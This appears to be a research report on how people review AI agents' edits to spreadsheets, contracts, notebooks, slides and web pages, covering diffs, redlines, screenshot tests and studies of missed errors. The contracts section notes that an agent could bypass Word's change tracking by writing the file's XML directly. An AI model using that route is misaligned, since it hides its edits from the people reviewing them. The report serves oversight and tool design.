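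Jansen and colleagues describe a classification that separates structural changes from changes to entered values, formulas and calculated values. A change to a calculated value is one where the formula stays the same but its inputs change. CompareXL leaves out changes to calculated values because it is meant to show what the user did. Jansen and colleagues go further and treat a spreadsheet as unchanged if only its data has changed, much as a program stays the same when someone runs it with new data.

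That makes sense for studying how formulas evolve, but a reviewer also needs to know the consequences of an edit. If an agent changes an exchange rate from 1.10 to 11.0, the one edited cell is easy to overlook, but the recalculated prices are obviously absurd. A useful display would list the edited cells first and show the most important recalculated results beneath each one. A tool can find these results by following references from the edited cell to the formulas that use it, as change impact analysis does with function calls.

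### How many errors people find

Researchers have planted errors in spreadsheets since the early 1990s to see how many of the errors people find. Panko's review of these experiments, *Thinking is Bad* (2008), reports that people working alone find 50% to 60% of them. In a 1993 experiment described in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), participants found 56% on average. Certified accountants did slightly better than business students, but experienced spreadsheet users did no better than inexperienced ones.

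Groups find more errors than individuals. In a 1999 experiment by Panko, people inspected a spreadsheet alone and then met in groups of three, which found 83% of the errors. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) combined the results of every possible group of three participants, without any meetings, and calculated that the average group would have corrected 81%. In Panko's experiment, too, the benefit came only from pooling errors that individuals had already found, so a team could probably skip the meeting and have two more people check the spreadsheet separately.

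If each person finds 50% to 60% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, three people should together find 88% to 94% (1 − 0.5³ and 1 − 0.4³). The actual figures are lower, which suggests that people tend to miss the same errors. Errors of omission are one likely reason. According to *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), participants in the 1999 experiment found omissions much less often than other errors.

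In all the experiments that Panko reviewed, people inspected every formula in a sheet. None of the experiments tested whether people find errors in a list of changes. With much less to read, people might well find more of the errors in edited cells. But a list could make omissions even harder to notice. Suppose the agent adds a product below the last row, and the total still covers only the old rows. The total's formula is wrong because it hasn't changed, so the list wouldn't include it.

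Meerkerk tested his comparison tool with six Excel users, but he asked them to rate it and didn't measure how many errors they caught.

### Tools that flag irregular formulas

Software can look for errors in a single version of a spreadsheet, without comparing it with an earlier one. *ExceLint* (2019) presents a tool that looks for formulas that break a rectangular pattern. If 999 price formulas multiply the cost by 1.2 and one in the middle multiplies it by 1.02, that one is probably a mistake. On 70 spreadsheets, ExceLint took a median of 5 seconds each, and its median precision and recall were both 100%.

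An earlier test of other tools, reported in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), gave a very different result. People without software found 54 of 97 errors that spreadsheet developers had made naturally, while two auditing programs found almost none. Even for errors made in carrying out a correct plan, the programs' success rate was only 1.88%.

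The difference is partly due to the tools, but the studies also covered different kinds of errors. ExceLint's figures are for formula errors, while the 2010 study included planning errors, such as choosing the wrong way to calculate a price, which may leave nothing irregular in the sheet. The medians also don't show ExceLint's worst results, because a median of 100% requires a perfect score on only about half the spreadsheets.

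An agent can make the same mistake in every row. If it changes all 1,000 prices from 1.2 to 1.02, the column still looks regular, but a comparison with the old version would reveal the change at once.

### Matching the rows of a data table

A data table, such as a list of orders, often has no formulas, and the order of its rows may not matter. If an agent sorts the shop's orders by date, a tool that aligns rows by position may report most of them as deleted and added. A better method is to match rows by a key, which is a column or combination of columns that identifies each row. Here the key is the order number:

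| Order number | Old amount | New amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 90 | 90 | Unchanged |
| 502 | 40 | 60 | Changed |
| 503 | 60 | 40 | Changed |
| 504 | 75 | – | Missing |
| 505 | – | 75 | Added |

Reliable matching requires each row's key to be unique and stay the same. If the agent renumbered order 504 as 505, the tool would still report one missing row and one added row. If two rows have the same order number, the tool can't determine which old row corresponds to which new one. According to its Google Workspace Marketplace listing, the *SheetDiff* add-on, which is unrelated to the 2010 research tool, matches rows by key columns and reports duplicate keys separately.

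The tool should compare the schema, meaning the table's columns and their data types, before it compares the rows. If the agent renames "amount" to "total", the reviewer should see one renamed column, not a deleted value and an added one in every row. Changing a column's type can also destroy information. Converting postcodes from text to numbers turns "00412" into 412, and a comparison that treats both as numbers will show no difference.

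Some tolerance is still useful. *AIDABench* (2026), a test of AI models on data analysis, includes an automatic checker that compares a model's spreadsheet with a reference file. It first checks the sheet names, dimensions, column headers and data types. Unless the task requires an exact layout, it accepts reordered rows and columns, extra columns, different ways of marking an empty cell, and tiny numerical differences. These rules are reasonable for grading, but a reviewer may want stricter ones, because an extra column could contain customers' private data.

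A tool can also compare aggregates, such as the number of rows or the sum of a column. Another Google Workspace Marketplace listing for an add-on called SheetDiff gives an example summary with the number of changed rows and the increase in the total amount. Such a summary makes a large comparison easier to understand, but aggregates alone can hide errors that cancel out. In the table of orders, both versions have four rows and a total of 265, although the versions differ for four of the five order numbers.

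A tool may check only a sample of a very large table. AIDABench's checker, for example, compares small sheets in full and samples large ones. Sampling usually catches widespread errors but can easily miss rare ones. If 1 row in 1,000 is wrong, a random sample of 100 rows has only about a 10% chance of including a wrong one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). A sample of about 3,000 rows raises the chance to 95%. When both versions are available and have a reliable key, a full comparison is usually worth the computing time.

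### What spreadsheet agents show their users

Many spreadsheet agents have no equivalent of a code editor's hunks and buttons. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical agent that changes the sheet directly and then summarizes what it did. A user who wants a full comparison can save a copy of the workbook first and compare the two files afterwards. Microsoft's Spreadsheet Compare can compare them, but Wichita State University's *Excel* guide notes that users can't accept or reject the differences it finds. They have to make any corrections by hand in the original file.

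Highlighting the changed cells may not be enough. Sabouri and colleagues first gave eight people an Excel add-in that paused after each step, described it and highlighted the affected cells. Four said the logic was still hidden behind the computed values. They could click on a cell to see its formula, but doing this for a large range was impractical.

The researchers then built PISTA, an agent that also shows the formula it applied at each step and the cells that formula reads and writes to. Users can ask about a step or correct it before the agent continues. If a correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them and keeps the earlier version for comparison. An older tool, ColDeco, also helps people check formulas from a language model by splitting them into intermediate columns.

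Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, completed one task with PISTA and another with a version that applied its changes all at once and summarized them.

| Average result | PISTA | Changes all at once |
|---|---|---|
| Share of task requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Problems detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

Participants explained the agent's work in significantly more detail after using PISTA (p = 0.015), and they rated its changes as easier to identify. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that oversight requires people to take part while the agent works, and that better review afterwards is not enough. The evidence for this is weak. The finished spreadsheets were about equally good, and the small difference in the number of problems detected is based on counts that include some problems the tool pointed out. The study also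 compared PISTA with an ordinary summary, so it doesn't show whether PISTA is better than a good list of changed formulas.

Only six of the 16 participants used the feature that shows the formulas and the cells they depend on. One said they felt less need to check thoroughly because they trusted PISTA more. Showing the formula an agent applied also helps less when the agent's mistake was to delete a formula. For the lamp, a reviewer who sees that the agent wrote 120 in C2 also needs to see that the cell used to contain "=B2*1.2".

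## Tracked changes in prose and contracts

A word processor can keep old and new text in the same file, so a person reading a contract can see what a clause used to say. Tracked changes are insertions and deletions that the program records as someone makes them, usually with the editor's name and the time. A redline is a marked-up contract that shows the differences between two drafts, and software can create one by comparing the drafts, even if nobody tracked the edits.

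### Edits that nobody recorded

If an agent revises the shop's contract with its lamp supplier in Word, the tracked changes are complete only if tracking was on for every edit. Someone can turn tracking off, or accept a change before sending the file, which removes the marks and keeps the new text.

An agent can also bypass tracking by writing to the file directly. A Word file is a compressed archive containing XML, a text format whose labelled elements can mark tracked insertions and deletions. If the agent changes the words without adding these elements, its edits won't appear as tracked changes. Editing the XML directly is also error-prone. In an example from *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026), an agent had to accept some tracked changes in a news article and reject others. It rebuilt the elements over a dozen steps and at one point produced unreadable XML. With a tool that lists the changes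 by number, it accepted eight and rejected six in one step.

A computed redline reveals untracked edits because it depends only on the two texts. The shop's developer should compare the new file with the last draft she read, since a later copy may already contain the agent's edits. She can also reject every tracked change in a copy of the new file. The result should match her old draft, and any difference is an untracked edit.

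However, a computed redline can't show which of two people made an edit, or that the agent added a sentence and then removed it.

### Words, moves and formatting

A line-based diff works badly for prose because many files store a whole paragraph as one line, so adding a single word causes the entire paragraph to be marked as changed. Tools for prose usually compare words instead. *Flexible Diff-ing in a Collaborative Writing System* (Neuwirth, Chandhok and colleagues, 1992) describes an early tool that lets co-authors adjust the comparison. The tool first applies Myers's algorithm to phrases. If an old phrase and its replacement have little in common, it marks the whole phrase, which avoids chance matches between common words such as "the" and "of". Otherwise, it compares the two phrases word by word.

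The tool can also join replacements that are close together, even if that marks an unchanged word between them as deleted and added again. Many readers preferred this less exact version.

Users can also hide small changes, for example by telling the tool to ignore a changed sentence if at least 70% of its words are the same. That would be dangerous in a contract, because the tool would hide a one-word change to a 16-word sentence, which leaves 94% of the words the same. Neuwirth and colleagues suggested that lawyers might need to see every change, but they had not tried the tool with lawyers.

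They thought that marking every change could distract co-authors from the meaning of the new draft. They based this hypothesis on early experience with their own group, its collaborators and some first-year students. They did not run a controlled experiment or count missed changes.

Moved paragraphs cause the same problem as moved functions. The 1992 tool reports a move when it finds identical text deleted in one place and inserted in another. If the agent moves a clause and changes one word in it, the texts no longer match, and the reviewer sees a full deletion and a full insertion, perhaps pages apart.

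Formatting can make a change hard to find. If the agent applies a new font, a comparison that includes formatting may mark every paragraph, which obscures the other edits. A comparison that ignores formatting will miss a sentence that someone has turned white on a white page. The developer can run the comparison once with formatting and once without. Automatic numbering requires a separate check of cross-references. If the agent inserts a new clause 5, the old clause 7 becomes clause 8, but a typed reference to "clause 7" stays the same and now points to the wrong clause. The redline doesn't mark the reference because its text hasn't changed.

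### One changed word or a rewritten clause

Suppose the lamp contract contains this clause:

```text
The Supplier shall replace any defective lamp within 14 days
after receiving notice from the Shop. The Supplier shall also
pay the cost of returning the defective lamp.
```

The developer asks the agent to make the contract easier to read, and the agent changes the first "shall" to "may". In contracts, "shall" usually creates a duty, while "may" gives a choice, so the supplier arguably no longer has to replace anything. Here is the change as a minimal edit, with the deleted word in square brackets and the new one in braces:

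```text
The Supplier [-shall-]{+may+} replace any defective lamp within
14 days after receiving notice from the Shop. The Supplier shall
also pay the cost of returning the defective lamp.
```

If the agent regenerates the whole clause, the redline might look like this:

```text
The Supplier [-shall replace-]{+may provide a replacement for+}
any [-defective-]{+faulty+} lamp within 14 days [-after receiving
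notice from-]{+of being notified by+} the Shop. The Supplier shall
also [-pay-]{+cover+} the cost of [-returning-]{+sending back+}
the [-defective-]{+faulty+} lamp.
```

The reviewer now has 24 marked words in six places instead of two words in one place. She could easily miss that the first replacement removes a duty, because it looks like more rewording. The other five may also cause harm. If another clause defines "defective" as failing within two years, the supplier could argue that "faulty" means something else.

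### Forcing small edits

A tool can prevent accidental rewriting by making the agent submit each edit as a quotation and a replacement. *FilingLoop* (2026), which tests agents on revising companies' official disclosures, uses this format. The quotation must contain at least five words and occur exactly once in the draft. The system rejects any edit that breaks these rules and tells the agent why. The lamp edit would look like this:

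```json
{"find": "The Supplier shall replace any",
 "replace": "The Supplier may replace any"}
```

Text the agent doesn't quote can't change. But the agent could quote the whole clause and replace all of it, because FilingLoop only instructs agents to keep edits minimal. A stricter tool could refuse edits that change more than a fifth of a paragraph unless the user asked for a rewrite. The agent could still write "may", but the word would be much easier to see.

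### Grouping edits by their effect

When the user wants a rewrite, a tool can group the edits instead. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) studies how clinicians correct medical notes written by a language model, and treats all changes made for the same reason as one "atomic edit". In the lamp clause, the two changes from "defective" to "faulty" would form one group, and the change from "shall" to "may" would be separate.

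Grouping edits by legal effect requires comparing what each draft obliges people to do. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes a method by Narendra and colleagues that breaks a template contract into key concepts and checks whether another contract agrees with them. A tool could apply this to two drafts by testing statements such as "The Supplier must replace defective lamps". That statement follows from the old clause but not the new one, so the tool could list the edit first.

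Such a tool would miss any effect that its list of statements doesn't cover, and language models can overlook small changes of meaning. The system in *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025), for example, struggles with revisions such as a bigger budget or a different milestone date. Using these groups to order the edits is therefore safer than hiding the ones labelled as style.

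### InkSync's warnings about new facts

In *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) tested an editor called InkSync with GPT-4, a leading model at the time. InkSync shows a language model's edits as separate suggestions inside the document, much as a code editor provides buttons for individual changes. If a suggestion adds new information, InkSync displays a warning and offers web searches to check it.

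In the first study, which left out the warnings, 52 people improved emails for an imaginary travel agency, each using three of six interfaces. With an ordinary chatbot, they had to copy its suggestions by hand, and their finished emails contained an average of 12.8 typos and informal phrases. With all four of InkSync's tools for suggesting edits, the average was 5.2. Most of that gain probably came from its automatic checks for typos and tone. When the chatbot's edits appeared as separate suggestions, people edited faster than with the ordinary chatbot, but the average was 11.6, which was not a significant improvement.

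The second study is closer to a test of review. The researchers had the model introduce subtle factual errors into about half of its replies to 35 participants. Participants excluded 23.4% of the inaccurate edits from their emails without warnings, and 43.5% with warnings and suggested searches. When the email also went through a separate audit, with all the model's text highlighted, the two stages together caught 73%.

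With verification, the average number of inaccurate edits people accepted fell from 2.3 to 1.7, or by about 26%. The paper's introduction gives the reduction as 44%, but that is roughly the share of inaccurate edits people did not accept. If everyone did the tasks in the order listed, practice may explain some of the improvement. The audit also gave people five more minutes to check.

Even with warnings, people accepted more than half of the false suggestions. The lamp clause would probably not trigger a warning about new facts, because replacing "shall" with "may" adds no fact to look up. No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated this test with a newer model or with contracts.

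### Damage over a series of edits

People who delegate a document to an agent often ask for several edits in a row. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much damage accumulates. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, including accounting and music notation, and asked for pairs of edits in which the second should undo the first. For example, a model had to split a ledger into one file per expense category, then merge the files in date order, which should restore the original ledger.

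Each run had ten such pairs, or 20 edits. The score measures how closely the final document matches the original, with 100 for a perfect match. A severe failure is a drop of at least 10 points in one pair of edits.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
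| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

On average, the first three models lost 25 points and all 19 lost about 50. The scoring depends on the type of document, so a 25-point loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score by many points, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't lower it at all.

Severe failures accounted for about 80% of the damage. A document can stay intact through several edits and then lose a lot in the next one, so a few clean redlines are a poor reason to stop checking. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the stronger ones mostly altered it, which is harder to notice because no text is missing. Longer documents also suffered more damage. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) and 59.9 on those of about 10,000.

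Laban and colleagues also gave four of the models tools for editing files and running code, and those models' final scores fell by another 6 points on average. But the models mostly wrote out files instead of making targeted changes, so the result doesn't show that requiring small edits fails.

These figures probably overstate the damage from a request to tidy a contract. The tasks required major reorganization, which proved harder than local changes in the study, and nobody checked the work between edits. Newer models may also do better, since GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 were only 16 months apart. But a redline helps least with reorganized documents, because so much of the text has moved. For the ledger, the developer could use an ordinary script to merge the agent's files by date and compare the result with the original.

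### What redlining agents in Word promise

Microsoft released a preview of a legal agent for Word in April 2026. According to Chauhan (2026), in *Word*, the agent inserts its edits through a fixed algorithm instead of having a language model write every revision directly. It produces tracked changes, keeps them separate from earlier ones and avoids unnecessary edits. The announcement gives no measurements for these claims. The Decoder reports in *Microsoft Copilot in Word can now track changes and manage comments* that Anthropic released a similar Word plugin based on Claude.

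Microsoft's documentation for Copilot's legal features, *Copilot for Legal*, says that Copilot can explain each tracked change and who benefits from it. It also warns that Copilot may miss relevant clauses in long documents and that fluent text is no sign of legal accuracy, and it requires a qualified person to review the output. A Microsoft sample prompt for Copilot's general editing features includes the instruction "don't rewrite whole sentences unless necessary", so users may still have to ask for small edits.

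### How models' redlines compare with lawyers'

Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby Starts Contract Benchmark, Launches Agent Research Group* (2026) describes RedlineBench, a test from the law firm Crosby and the AI data company micro1. Both have a commercial interest in legal AI, but they publish detailed results. Lawyers and four models negotiated simulated software contracts in Word files. In the table, an inline edit is one that affects less than 30% of a paragraph.

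| Who made the edits | Inline edits | Edits per changed paragraph | Average length of an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 48.6% | 3.10 | 101 characters |
| Claude Fable 5 | 37.7% | 1.20 | 318 characters |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.8% | 1.06 | 464 characters |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 27.2% | 1.06 | 518 characters |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 1.11 | 510 characters |

micro1 concludes that lawyers edit more precisely. The data support this, but the gap is smaller than the last column suggests. Multiplying the last two columns shows that lawyers marked about 313 characters per changed paragraph, while the models marked between 382 and 566. Part of the difference could come from the editing scripts the models used, because a tool can mark the same rewrite as one long replacement or several short ones.

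The models also rarely objected to the other side's edits. They met 80–99% of the lawyers' criteria for edits they should accept, but only 6–50% of the criteria for edits they should reject. A model can meet an acceptance criterion by leaving the edit alone, so the high scores aren't evidence of good judgement. If the supplier itself changed "shall" to "may", an agent reviewing the contract for the shop might well leave the change in.

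RedlineBench tested models in its own setup, so its results don't show how well the agents sold for Word perform. An earlier study, Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report*, compared four commercial tools with lawyers on seven tasks, including redlining. LawSites' *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that the best performer, Harvey Assistant, beat the lawyers in four of the six tasks it entered and tied in one. But vendors chose which tasks to enter, and LexisNexis withdrew from all but one of its tasks after the report was written. Success at summarizing documents is also weak evidence of skill at redlining.

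Neither test measured what happens when a lawyer reviews an agent's redline. Researchers could test this by changing "shall" to "may" in the lamp contract, showing one group of lawyers the change as a single marked word and another group the same change inside a rewritten clause, and counting how many in each group notice it.

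## Comparing notebooks, images, slides and user interfaces

Agents also edit files that people judge partly by how they look, such as charts, web pages and slides. A computational notebook is a single file made up of text cells and code cells. It saves the output of each code cell, such as a table or chart, directly below the code.

### A one-line edit in a notebook file

Suppose the shop has a notebook that charts all orders large enough for the discount. The agent changes ">=" to ">" in one cell and runs the notebook again. Jupyter, the most common notebook software, stores notebooks in JSON, a text format for labelled data, so Git can compare the two versions line by line. Much simplified, the diff looks like this:

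```diff
-  "execution_count": 4,
+  "execution_count": 9,
   "outputs": [
-    "image/png": "iVBORw0KGgoAAAANSUhEUgAAAjcAAAG..."
+    "image/png": "iVBORw0KGgoAAAANSUhEUgAAAjcAAAH..."
   ],
   "source": [
-    "large = orders[orders.total >= 100]"
+    "large = orders[orders.total > 100]"
```

Jupyter saves a chart as a single line of text that can run to tens of thousands of characters. It also saves an execution count for each code cell, which records the order in which the cells ran and can change whenever someone reruns a cell. If an agent reruns 30 cells, the reviewer might have to scroll past 30 new counts and a dozen re-encoded charts to find the one edit to the code.

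The comparison tool nbdime avoids this by comparing cells instead of lines. According to Jupyter's *Diffing and merging notebooks*, it first matches old cells with new ones by looking for a longest common subsequence, as line-based tools do. Unlike those tools, it accepts two cells as the same if their code is approximately equal. It then compares the code, outputs and metadata (such as display settings) of each matched pair separately. In a browser, it shows charts as pictures. For the shop's notebook, the reviewer would see one changed line of code with the old and new charts.

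The notebook diff design has no "move" operation, so a cell that the agent moved appears as a deletion and an addition. ManKier's *nbdiff* (2024) lists an option to hide all outputs, which makes the code edit easier to find but hides the chart that shows its effect.

### Charts that no longer match the code

A saved chart may not match what the current code produces, because people can run cells in any order and Jupyter doesn't warn them when an output is out of date. *How Scientists Use Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) reports that scientists sometimes forgot to rerun a cell after editing it.

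Rerunning a cell can also cause the problem. *FlowBook* (Freund, Berger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scientist who multiplies a column of air-quality readings by 1.8 to calibrate them, then changes 1.8 to 1.85 and reruns only that cell. The column already contains the corrected readings, so the total correction becomes 1.8 × 1.85, or 3.33, and the next chart shows unhealthy air. In a diff, a reviewer would see a small code change and a very different chart, with no sign that the chart is wrong.

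FlowBook, the tool that Freund and colleagues built, records which variables and table columns each cell reads and writes. It blocks a cell from overwriting data that the same cell or an earlier one has read, and it labels outputs that may be out of date. In 61 notebooks from the data-science competition site Kaggle, it flagged 203 cells. For 62% of them, rerunning cells changed a visible output and left the notebook inconsistent. These results show how easily notebooks become inconsistent, but they don't measure how many saved outputs were already wrong.

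The most reliable check is to restart the notebook, run every cell from the top and compare the new outputs with the saved ones. This can take minutes or hours if the notebook loads a lot of data or trains a model, and some readers skip it. In *NotebookRAG* (2026), most participants who judged the quality of notebooks ran at least some cells, but several only read the saved content.

If the outputs differ, the reviewer should also run the old version before blaming the agent's edit. *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) cites a large study in which only 4.90% of public notebooks reproduced their results at first. Trying other cell orders raised the figure to 15.04%.

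### Ways to compare two images

Review tools can display two versions of an image in several ways:

| View | What the reviewer sees | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | Both versions in full | Her eyes have to jump between them |
| Swipe | A divider she drags, with one version on each side | She sees only one version of any spot at a time |
| Overlay | One version, partly transparent, on top of the other | Faint changes blend in, and misaligned images blur |
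| Computed difference | Marks on the pixels that differ | The marks depend on a threshold |

Lobo, Pietriga and Appert, in *An Evaluation of Interactive Map Comparison Techniques*, tested five techniques on real maps to which they had added six types of difference. Overlaying the maps reportedly worked better than placing them side by side. This may not hold for web pages, because an agent's new version may have moved everything down, whereas two maps of the same area already line up.

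A computed difference view compares the colours of each pair of pixels in the same position. A tool can also reduce the result to a single number:

*share changed = pixels whose difference exceeds the threshold ÷ all pixels*

The threshold keeps the tool from counting tiny colour variations, but the share of changed pixels can be a poor guide to a change's importance. Suppose the shop's website has a 1,280 × 720 pixel banner, with a price on a background of black and white horizontal stripes, each four pixels high. If the background moves down by one pixel, one row in every four changes colour, which is about 230,000 pixels. If the price changes from 120 to 180, perhaps 60 pixels change.

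| Edit | Pixels changed | Share changed |
|---|---|---|
| Background moves down one pixel | about 230,400 | 25% |
| Price changes from 120 to 180 | about 60 | 0.0065% |

A test that fails when more than 0.1% of the pixels change would report the harmless shift and miss the wrong price.

Perceptual measures are designed to match human judgement better. A widely used one, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small windows of the two images by average brightness, contrast and the correlation between their patterns. It multiplies the three results, and a score of 1 means the windows are identical. SSIM gives a high score to an image that is only slightly brighter than before, even if every pixel has changed.

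It doesn't solve the banner problem, though. In a window eight pixels high, the shifted stripes have the same brightness and contrast as before, but their correlation is only 0.5, so the score is about 0.5. The new price affects only a few windows, so the average for the whole image stays close to 1. Aligning the images first would correct the shift, and comparing the text would reveal the new price.

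### Missing a change in plain view

People can also miss large differences between two pictures. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, tested this with 48 colour photographs of everyday scenes. In each, they recoloured, moved or removed one object. The original and altered photographs alternated on a screen, with an 80-millisecond blank between images, until the observer noticed the change or a minute had passed. Ten people took part in each experiment.

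| Condition | Average alternations | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks, change to a prominent object | 7.3 | 4.7 seconds |
| Blanks, change to a background detail | 17.1 | 10.9 seconds |
| No blanks | 1.4 | 0.9 seconds |

An object counted as prominent if at least three of five other people mentioned it when describing the scene. Changes to background details took longer to find, even though they covered a larger area on average. Some took more than 80 alternations, or about 50 seconds.

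Rensink and colleagues explain that a change normally creates a flicker of motion that attracts attention. A blank shown between two images makes the whole screen flicker, so observers have to search the scene piece by piece. This is a good reason for review tools to let people switch between two aligned versions in the same place without a blank or a loading delay. A side-by-side view probably requires much the same search, because nothing moves when the reviewer looks from one picture to the other.

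The times don't carry over to review tools, because a reviewer can study both versions for as long as she likes and the tool can mark the differences. But the observers knew that each pair of photographs contained exactly one change, whereas someone who checks an agent's new banner may find the change she asked for and stop looking for others.

In another experiment, observers found changes much faster when they first read a word or two naming the object that had changed. Naming the wrong object slowed them slightly, but not significantly. An accurate summary of an agent's edits might help reviewers in the same way.

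### Screenshot tests for user interfaces

Web developers use visual regression tests to find unintended changes in how a page looks. The test software opens the page in a browser and saves a screenshot as the baseline. After the code changes, it takes a new screenshot, compares the two and highlights any differences. A person then either approves the new screenshot, which becomes the next baseline, or has the page fixed.

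Visual regression tests can reveal effects that are hard to see in a code diff. In *What Are Developers Actually Discussing When Visual Regression Tests Fail?*, Watanabe, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) classified 189 differences flagged by the testing service Chromatic. Layout problems were the most common, at 39.7%. In 17 cases some content had disappeared, and in 13 a component was in the wrong state, for example displaying an undefined value. One unwanted colour change came from an earlier pull request that had modified seemingly unrelated files.

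Pull requests with links to Chromatic results took a median of 4.5 days to merge, compared with 1.2 days for pull requests with images from the same projects. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that the test results prompt substantive review. But the pull requests with Chromatic links were also larger, and the researchers found them by searching for comments that linked to the results. Their sample therefore leaves out cases where someone approved a new screenshot without discussing it.

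Those unrecorded approvals are especially risky when one edit affects many screenshots. Suppose the agent changes the colour of the shop's buttons and 40 screenshots differ. In 39 of them only the colour changed, but in the last one the checkout button is missing. If the developer looks at the first few and approves all 40, the page without the button becomes the baseline. Later tests will pass while the button is missing and report a difference when someone restores it. A tool can reduce this risk by grouping identical differences, so the missing button appears separately from the colour changes.

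### How often the alarms are false

A pixel comparison also reports differences that nobody needs to fix. A browser may smooth the edges of letters differently, or the page may contain a date or an advertisement that changes. *XBIDetective* (2025), which compares screenshots from different browsers, found that cookie notices and other pop-ups caused false alarms. The tool closes the most common types of pop-up automatically, but some remain. It made fewer errors when it compared two versions of the same browser.

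*Beyond Pixel Diffs* (Zhang, Le and colleagues, 2026) measured false alarms on 1,961 pairs of screenshots, set aside for testing from a collection of 9,906. A language model had made one change to each web page, either meaningful, such as removing a button, or harmless in the researchers' judgment, such as a small shift. The table gives the share of each kind of change that each method reported.

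| Method | Harmless differences reported | Meaningful changes reported |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel comparison | 100% | 100% |
| Pixel comparison with some tolerance | 93.3% | 97.9% |
| SEN (trained on these pages) | 3.7% | 96.2% |
| RMNet (trained on these pages) | 2.6% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B (no training on them) | 78.4% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B (no training on them) | 0.4% | 65.7% |

The trained models did much better than pixel comparison, but the test favoured them. They were trained on pages altered by the same 37 rules as the test pages, while pixel comparison was almost bound to fail because the harmless edits were real changes to the page. The test also left out random variation between two captures of an unchanged page, which pixel comparison with some tolerance might handle well. The two general-purpose models were small and several generations old, so their results are weak evidence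 of how current models would perform.

Reporting that something changed is also easier than describing the change. The trained models wrote a sentence about each pair of screenshots, but these often differed considerably from the reference descriptions, so a reviewer should still look at the screenshots.

Zhang and colleagues tested software, and Watanabe and colleagues studied differences that people had discussed. Neither measured how many of an agent's unwanted visual changes reviewers catch.

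### Comparing page elements

A tool can avoid many false alarms by comparing the elements of a page, such as buttons and headings, instead of its pixels. In *Visual Testing of GUIs by Abstraction*, Kraus, Rößler and Sulzmann (2020) describe a tool that defines structural relations between elements and ignores changes that don't matter to the user. They report that it reliably detects changes in web pages, though two of them worked for the company ReTest, which is named on the paper.

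For the shop's banner, a comparison of elements could list the new price as one text change and ignore the one-pixel shift. But it might miss a photograph that the agent replaced with another of the same name and size. A tool that compares only the page's HTML also misses layout and styling errors that appear when the browser draws the page. Comparing both elements and screenshots would catch more, but reviewers would have more differences to check.

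### Slides and what they hide

Slides raise the same problems as web pages, and they can also change order. Suppose the agent edits a presentation for the shop's owner:

| Position | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sales | Plans |
| 2 | Prices (lamp 120) | Sales |
| 3 | Plans | Prices (lamp 130) |

If an agent moves one slide and edits a number on another, a comparison by position can report three changed slides. *Comparing and managing multiple versions of slide presentations* (Drucker, Petschnigg and Agrawala, 2006) proposes a general framework for computing similarities and differences between slides. With a similarity measure, a tool can compare every old slide with every new one, pair the most similar, and report a move when the order has changed. It can then match the text boxes, pictures and charts within each pair. Slides based on the same template are harder to pair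 because they have so much in common.

Images of the slides don't show everything the agent may have changed. The patent application *Methods and systems for comparing presentation slide decks* (Google Patents, 2011) mentions animation sequences, multimedia and slide masters, which are templates that control the appearance of many slides. Speaker notes and hidden slides are also easy to overlook, and a chart may contain a spreadsheet that the audience never sees.

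PowerPoint's Compare feature combines two presentations and shows the differences, according to Indezine's *Working with Slides*. As with a spreadsheet, the developer needs a copy from before the agent started. She should also read the notes for every slide the agent edited, even if the notes haven't changed. If the notes for the price slide still give the lamp's old price of 120, no comparison will mark them, and the owner may read out the wrong price.
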